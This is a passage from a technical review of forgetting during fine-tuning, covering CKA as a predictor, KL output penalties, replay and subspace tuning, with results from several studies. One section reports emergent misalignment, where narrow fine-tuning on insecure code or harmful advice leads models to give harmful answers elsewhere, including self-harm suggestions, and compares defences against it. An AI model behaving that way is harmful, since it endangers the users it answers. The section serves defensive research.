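For CLIP, measures of feature change on new-task images have predicted forgetting very well. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on satellite images and on pet breeds, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at four learning rates with three random seeds each. Xia measured forgetting as the share of zero-shot accuracy lost on CIFAR-100, and computed each measure of feature change on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task. One measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among images before and after fine-tuning and equals 1 if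 the pattern is unchanged.

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy kept, satellite images and pets | The same, textures and traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of features | +0.96 | +0.95 |
| Change in final image vectors | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |

The right-hand column comes from 48 more runs that Xia added after settling the analysis. CKA after the first of six epochs predicted the final result about as well as CKA after the last.

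These figures are not directly comparable with the R² values for the parity network, because a rank correlation measures only whether the order is right. They do show that activation distance's poor results on that network don't rule out every feature measure. CKA, for example, ignores rotations of the features, which L1 and L2 distances count as change.

Learning rate accounts for much of the correlation between the distances and forgetting. Higher rates increased all the distances and usually increased forgetting. In full fine-tuning on satellite images, for example, the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy lost rose from 45% to 96%. Within a single dataset and training method, CKA's average correlation with forgetting was lower, at 0.79. The 96 runs cover only 32 distinct settings, and on the first 16, Xia could not statistically distinguish CKA from weight change as a predictor of forgetting.

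Xia also compared models that had learned the new task about equally well, which is a fairer test of a predictor. Among the satellite runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, a randomly chosen run would keep 41.2% of CIFAR-100 accuracy on average. The run with the best CKA kept 50.1%, and the run whose final image vectors had changed least kept 56.9%. On textures, the run with the smallest weight change kept only 23.0%, while another similarly accurate run kept 86.2%.

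Forgetting also depended on which weights changed. Training only the last block of CLIP's image encoder at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, yet it kept 83.8% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning. Xia did not measure KL between the models' outputs, so it is unknown whether KL would have ranked these runs better than CKA.

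## When output penalties preserve behaviour and when they fail

Training with an output penalty requires choosing a set of inputs, a penalty strength, and a reference model whose outputs are worth keeping. A poor choice of any of these can leave the old behaviour unprotected or stop the model from learning the new task.

### Inputs from the new task

The new task's own data are the easiest inputs to obtain. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used only these when they added new classes to an image classifier, because they assumed the original training images were no longer available. Before training, they ran the original network on every new image and recorded its probabilities for the old classes. They then trained the network to classify the new images correctly while reproducing the recorded probabilities. Before comparing the network's old-class probabilities with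 the recorded ones, they took the square root of each probability and rescaled each set to sum to one, which gives small probabilities more weight.

The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy AlexNet, an early convolutional network, lost while learning each of four new tasks. Joint training still uses the old images and labels, so it indicates how much of the loss was avoidable.

| New task | Plain fine-tuning | Output penalty | Joint training |
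|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

On the three photographic tasks, the penalty prevented between half and two-thirds of the loss. It also made the network 0.3 to 0.8 points better at the new task than plain fine-tuning did. On digits, it prevented little more than a quarter of the loss. Joint training lost almost nothing there, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks. The penalty was less effective on digits because the original network's outputs on digit images carry little information about how it classifies photographs.

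Li and Hoiem also compared their output penalty with a penalty on squared weight changes, at several strengths and on two pairs of tasks, and the output penalty gave the better trade-off. This comparison is fairer than most of those on CLIP, which tested only one strength. Replacing their measure of output change with other reasonable ones made little difference. Their method did much worse on CLIP in the later ImageNet-RIB tests.

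*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer old inputs. For a small update, it bounds the rise in old-task loss by a constant times the KL divergence between the models before and after the update, averaged over the old task's prompts. The bound can't hold in general, because a step of size ε can change the loss in proportion to ε but changes KL only in proportion to ε². It is reasonable near a minimum of the old loss, where the first-order change in loss vanishes. KL on the new task's prompts can replace KL on the old ones only if the two kinds of prompt exercise the model in similar ways.

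### Stored, public and self-generated inputs

Storing some old examples is the most direct solution. In their shuffled-digits experiment, Benjamin and colleagues divided 1,024 stored examples equally among the earlier tasks, which left only about 146 per task by the eighth and last one. They also stored the network's outputs on each example, recorded at the end of the task that the example came from.

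As a control, Benjamin and colleagues trained another network on the same stored images with their labels, using them in one of every ten training steps. This preserved performance on the first task less well than matching the old outputs did, possibly because the network overfitted to the small memory. A stored output also contains more information than a label, because it includes the probabilities of the nine other digits. Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own penalty but took the settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence from earlier publications, so the evidence that their penalty outperforms EWC is weaker than the evidence that it does not outperform Synaptic Intelligence.

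If no old examples were kept, an output penalty may still work when computed on public data. In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on eleven classification tasks in sequence. They penalised differences between the model's image-text probabilities and those of the original CLIP. By default, they computed this penalty on 100,000 ImageNet images and captions made from ImageNet's class names. They then varied either the images or the texts. In the table, "tasks not yet trained" is the average zero-shot accuracy on each task before the model was trained on it.

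| Images for the penalty | Texts for the penalty | Tasks not yet trained (%) | All tasks at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No penalty | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Current task | ImageNet classes | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Flowers | ImageNet classes | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet classes | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| ImageNet | Current task's classes | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 random sentences | 58.7 | 83.8 |
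| ImageNet | 13,000 web captions | 58.9 | 84.0 |

Before any training, CLIP scored 69.4% on the first measure and 65.3% on the second.

Images from the current task protected the other tasks as well as ImageNet images did, but the model learned less well, reaching a final accuracy of 80.2% compared with 83.0% for ImageNet images. This is presumably because the task loss and the penalty conflict when applied to the same images. The choice of texts affected protection more than the choice of images, though random sentences did almost as well as real captions. Experiments with Lipsum-FT, which also uses random text, are consistent with this.

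Variety among the images mattered more than their number. A thousand images from all of ImageNet gave 56.3% on untrained tasks, while images from a single ImageNet class gave 53.1%. (Ten thousand images did better than a hundred thousand, so differences of about a point may be noise.)

Zheng and colleagues also compared feature distance with output distance on the same inputs, a control missing from the experiments with FRR-FT. Penalising absolute changes in features gave 47.6% on untrained tasks, while penalising changes in output probabilities gave 56.8%. This is fairly direct evidence for matching outputs, although the ablation has only one result for the feature penalty, and a different penalty strength might have done better.

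Even the best output penalty left CLIP 10.5 points below its original accuracy on untrained tasks. Adding a penalty on squared weight changes raised accuracy on these tasks from 58.9% to 67.6% but lowered final accuracy by 0.6 points. Averaging the weights during training as well brought accuracy on untrained tasks to 68.1% and final accuracy to 83.6%. The combination probably worked so well because weight penalties restrain changes that don't affect the model's outputs on the chosen images and texts. The ablation has no result for the weight penalty alone, so it is unclear how much the output penalty contributed to the final score.

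Language models can generate the inputs for an output penalty. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sampled text from it and penalised forward KL divergence on that text. The only part of this divergence that depends on the fine-tuned weights is the ordinary next-token loss on the frozen copy's text, so next-token training on that text has, on average, the same gradient as the KL penalty. The KL gradient is less noisy because it uses the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the sampled token.

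A model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse their digits, sort them and add them modulo 1,000, in that order. Without replay, its accuracy on each task collapsed when it moved to the next. When it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot none of them. In a more realistic test, a 205-million-parameter model was pre-trained on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. A KL penalty on self-generated text reduced forgetting about as well as one on real pre-training text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, although people often expect it to forget less because it trains so few weights.

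A chat model is harder to sample from, because it is normally given a question to answer. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced openings of medical abstracts, essays and computer programs, much like pre-training data. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty on the sampled text almost eliminated forgetting on general-knowledge and science tests, and so did one on the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. Next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a new kind of text as well as Verilog. A KL penalty only requires the model's predictions on the text to stay the same, so the source of the text matters less.

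Altered copies of the new task's images, as in FRR-FT, are another substitute for old inputs, though they keep the original subject matter.

### How strong the penalty should be

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how penalty strength affects learning and forgetting. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 chat models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with only 1,000 training examples per task. The penalty was β times the reverse KL on the new task's data. In some runs, they also mixed in next-token training on public web text as a rough substitute for the original pre-training data.

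In the table, forgetting is the average drop across six general benchmarks, so a negative number is an improvement. Learning is the gain, from a starting score of about 81, in similarity to the reference answers. Both are averages over the four models.

| β | Forgetting | Learning | Forgetting, with web text | Learning, with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
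| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A penalty coefficient of 0.001 nearly halved forgetting without reducing learning. At 0.01, forgetting fell by 92%, but the model lost just over a quarter of its gain on the new tasks. At 0.1, the model forgot nothing but learned little. Combining web text with the 0.001 coefficient preserved all of the learning and removed about four-fifths of the forgetting.

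Without these measures, the damage was severe for such short training, and larger models forgot more. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and scored slightly below what the 1.5-billion-parameter model had scored before fine-tuning.

These results differ from those of Marek and colleagues on two points. First, next-token training on substitute text helped here but did harm in Marek and colleagues' experiments with Llama. Second, when Riemer and colleagues replayed text generated by the model, it was not varied enough to help. The sampling method probably matters, since Marek and colleagues got quite varied text by prompting the model with only the start marker.

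Sometimes no penalty strength lets a model learn new behaviour without losing the old. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and compared it with a copy trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With a KL penalty on self-generated text, the lightly trained copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model improved at Spanish only when it got worse at English, and a penalty strong enough to prevent the forgetting also prevented the learning. It had too little spare capacity to learn new outputs while preserving all the old ones. Developers often train small models on far more data than usual to make them cheaper to run, and such models may be the hardest to protect from forgetting.

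In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked reasoning in science, finance, pathology and medicine, and added a reverse KL penalty at several strengths. Weak penalties didn't prevent forgetting, and stronger ones held back learning without preserving the older abilities.

A constraint on the weights worked much better. Their method, Subspace Tuning, breaks each weight matrix W into a sum of simple parts,

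W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where part i responds to inputs along vᵢ, writes its result along uᵢ and has strength σᵢ. The method lets training change only the weakest 1% of these directions. If U and V contain the protected uᵢ and vᵢ, each update ΔW becomes

(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

which leaves the strongest 99% of the parts exactly as they were. Across models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on science cost 30 to 40 points on general benchmarks. With Subspace Tuning, the models from 8 billion parameters upwards stayed within about a point of their original scores and learned more science as well. They also stayed closer to the original model's output probabilities on Wikipedia text, although the method never computes those probabilities during training.

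Chavan et al. and Riemer et al. penalised the same divergence but got opposite results. Training length may be one reason, since some of the science runs used 45,000 long examples. Another possible reason is that a model can match the original's next-token probabilities on scientific reasoning and still lose the ability to write working code or follow formatting instructions. A KL penalty on general text would have tested the second explanation.

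### Defences against emergent misalignment

Sometimes the goal is to preserve a model's general decency. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to everyday questions, including suggestions of self-harm. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would want to prevent this without blocking ordinary customisation.

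Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four training sets of insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The KL penalty and LDIFS, the feature penalty developed for CLIP, both used the harmful training data as inputs.

- Persona vectors: during training, add to the model's activations a direction associated with "evil" answers, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
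- Inoculation prompting: train with an instruction to be evil, so that the bad answers become a response to that instruction.
- Interleaving: mix in 5% of harmless examples from a general collection.
- Interleaving++: choose those examples by how much less likely they are under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, and leave out refusals.

A second model graded answers to 24 general questions (eight questions, each in three formats) and to held-out questions from the training domain. The first two result columns below give the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four training sets. The other two columns show how well the models learned harmless tasks. One task is arithmetic with swapped symbols, so that "+" might mean "×", averaged over the three versions with swaps, and the other is answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

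| Training | General questions | Training domain | Swapped arithmetic (%) | Faroese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

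The KL penalty prevented 92% of the misalignment on general questions, although training never included such questions. It also reduced incoherent answers to 1.3%, from 18.1% without a defence. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model. But the penalty nearly halved what the models learned from the training data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because a customer's narrow task may look odd and still be legitimate, though in this case the training data taught harmful advice.

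Swapped arithmetic is a clearer example of a KL penalty preventing learning. With the penalty, the model scored no better on any of the three versions than it did before training. On Faroese, where the untrained model scored zero, the penalty did no harm and may have helped, so a KL penalty doesn't always stop the model from learning something quite new.

LDIFS had almost no effect. Its results hardly changed as its coefficient rose from 0.01 to 1, which suggests that the penalty was too weak throughout that range. A stronger penalty might behave differently, so this isn't much evidence against feature distance in general.

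The best KL strength differed between training sets. With insecure code, a coefficient of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely changed the training task score, from 51.6% to 50.2%. With legal advice, the same coefficient reduced general misalignment only from 25.3% to 18.4%. A coefficient of 0.1 reduced general misalignment to 3.0%, but it also reduced misalignment on legal questions from 22.7% to 9.2%. A provider that doesn't know what data its customers will upload therefore can't choose one coefficient that works for every dataset.

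In a smaller reinforcement learning experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained without a defence improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics. KL penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 reduced the final score to 88%, 78% and 61%, the last below the starting point. Persona vectors reduced the final score to 38% at the strength used in the main experiment, while interleaving did not lower it.

Interleaving++ had the best overall results without measuring distance from the reference model during training. It adds examples of good behaviour on other inputs, so the model's behaviour in the training domain can still change. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Anna Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment spreads after only a little further training without the KL term, so a provider who relies on a penalty has to keep applying it.

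### When the reference model is wrong

A penalty on output changes applies to wrong answers as much as to right ones. On the new task's inputs, the labels can overcome it. Suppose the right answer is c, the reference model gives it probability p_c, and training can reach any set of probabilities q. With a forward KL penalty of strength λ, training minimises

−log q_c + λ · KL(p, q)

and the result is

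q_c = (1 + λp_c) / (1 + λ)

However wrong the reference model is, the right answer gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + λ). With reverse KL, the result instead satisfies

log(q_c / (1 − q_c)) = log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) + 1/(λq_c)

which guarantees no minimum. For λ = 1, the right answer ends up with these probabilities:

| Reference model's probability | After forward KL | After reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
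| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The two penalties are nearly the same where the reference model is unsure, but reverse KL makes errors much harder to correct where the reference model is confidently wrong.

This may be why performance suffered on swapped arithmetic but not on Faroese. The original model gives almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, while the new task requires 8. On a Faroese question, it may have had no strong preference. Kaczér and colleagues write their penalty with the fine-tuned model first, which suggests reverse KL.

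However, the formula does not explain a complete failure. At their coefficient of 0.1, even an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million probability should reach a probability of about 0.69. Either training was too short or the penalty was stronger than its coefficient suggests. For example, if a program sums KL over an answer's tokens but averages the task loss over them, a coefficient of 0.1 on a 50-token answer acts like a coefficient of 5. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable without such details.

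An output penalty is lowest when the fine-tuned model copies the reference model exactly, including its errors, and inputs outside the new task have no labels to correct those errors. For example, the original CLIP recognises only 59.4% of handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues used their full method to train it on a sequence of tasks, and its accuracy on digits averaged 61.8% during the seven tasks before digits, so the method successfully preserved a poor classifier. Training on digits then fixed the problem, and accuracy was still 98.7% at the end of the sequence. CLIP's original answers on wildlife-camera photographs are not worth preserving either.

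Outdated knowledge is harder to deal with. If a language model is fine-tuned to learn that a company has a new director, text sampled from the old model may name the previous one, and a KL penalty on that text would counteract the correction. Zheng and colleagues leave correcting false or outdated information to future work. Removing the affected texts from the penalty's inputs would help, but only if someone can identify them.

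The reference model can also be out of date because the trained model has improved since. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied abilities that language models gain during reinforcement learning and lose before it ends. They collected a model's successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. For each problem, they compared the best accuracy reached at any checkpoint with the accuracy at the end. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned programming this way, accuracy dropped by an average of 12.4 points with the answers in their original order and 4.3 points with them shuffled.

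A penalty on distance from the initial model can't protect these gains, because the initial model doesn't have them, and it may pull the model back towards its earlier failures. Training on the model's own past successes supplies the information about these gains that the initial model lacks. When Shen and colleagues mixed earlier successes into the ordered training, the drop shrank by 2.0 points for Llama and by 6.9 of the original 7.3 points for a small Qwen model.

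Another solution is to replace the reference model as training proceeds. Marek and colleagues froze a new copy of the model before each task, and Benjamin and colleagues recorded the model's outputs at the end of each task. An updated reference preserves what the model recently learned, along with any damage from recent training. When Zheng and colleagues used the model from the previous task as the reference instead of the original CLIP, accuracy on untrained tasks fell from 56.8% to 53.9%, and final accuracy from 83.0% to 80.7%.

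### The computing cost

Weight penalties require little computation. L2-SP needs a stored copy of the reference weights and a few operations per weight at each step, however many examples the step uses. EWC also stores one importance value per weight, which it computes once, before training.

An output penalty needs the reference model's outputs on every input. If these come from a frozen copy during training, each batch requires a second forward pass. Riemer and colleagues put the total at 1.5 times the compute of ordinary full fine-tuning, assuming that a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice as much, which would make the total about 1.33 times. The frozen copy also takes up as much memory as the model's weights.

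LoRA removes most of the extra memory use, because switching off its added matrices turns the fine-tuned model back into the reference model, with no need for a second copy. It saves less computation, because the two models have different activations after the first layer with added matrices, so the batch still has to go through all the large weight matrices twice. Riemer and colleagues nevertheless suggest that LoRA makes the extra computation small as well.

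Recording the outputs in advance avoids the second pass. Li and Hoiem did this, and their method was only slightly slower than plain fine-tuning. Recording suits a classifier with 1,000 classes and a fixed set of images, but not randomly altered images, which are different each time. It also takes a lot of storage for language models. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full outputs for a million tokens of text would take 300 gigabytes.

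Inputs from outside the new task also add computation, because the model being trained has to run forward and backward passes on them too. Riemer and colleagues used one web text per training example, which doubled the computation. Marek and colleagues added less by making each replay batch a quarter the size of the task batch. By the usual estimate, this adds about a third to the computation for full fine-tuning, including the reference model's forward pass but not the one-off generation of the text.

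Replay can also save computation. Low learning rates reduce forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that below a certain point, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed. With replay, they could use a high rate and finish much sooner with little forgetting. They saved more time by mixing old and new text in the same batch and training on both with the ordinary next-token loss, which avoided a second forward pass.
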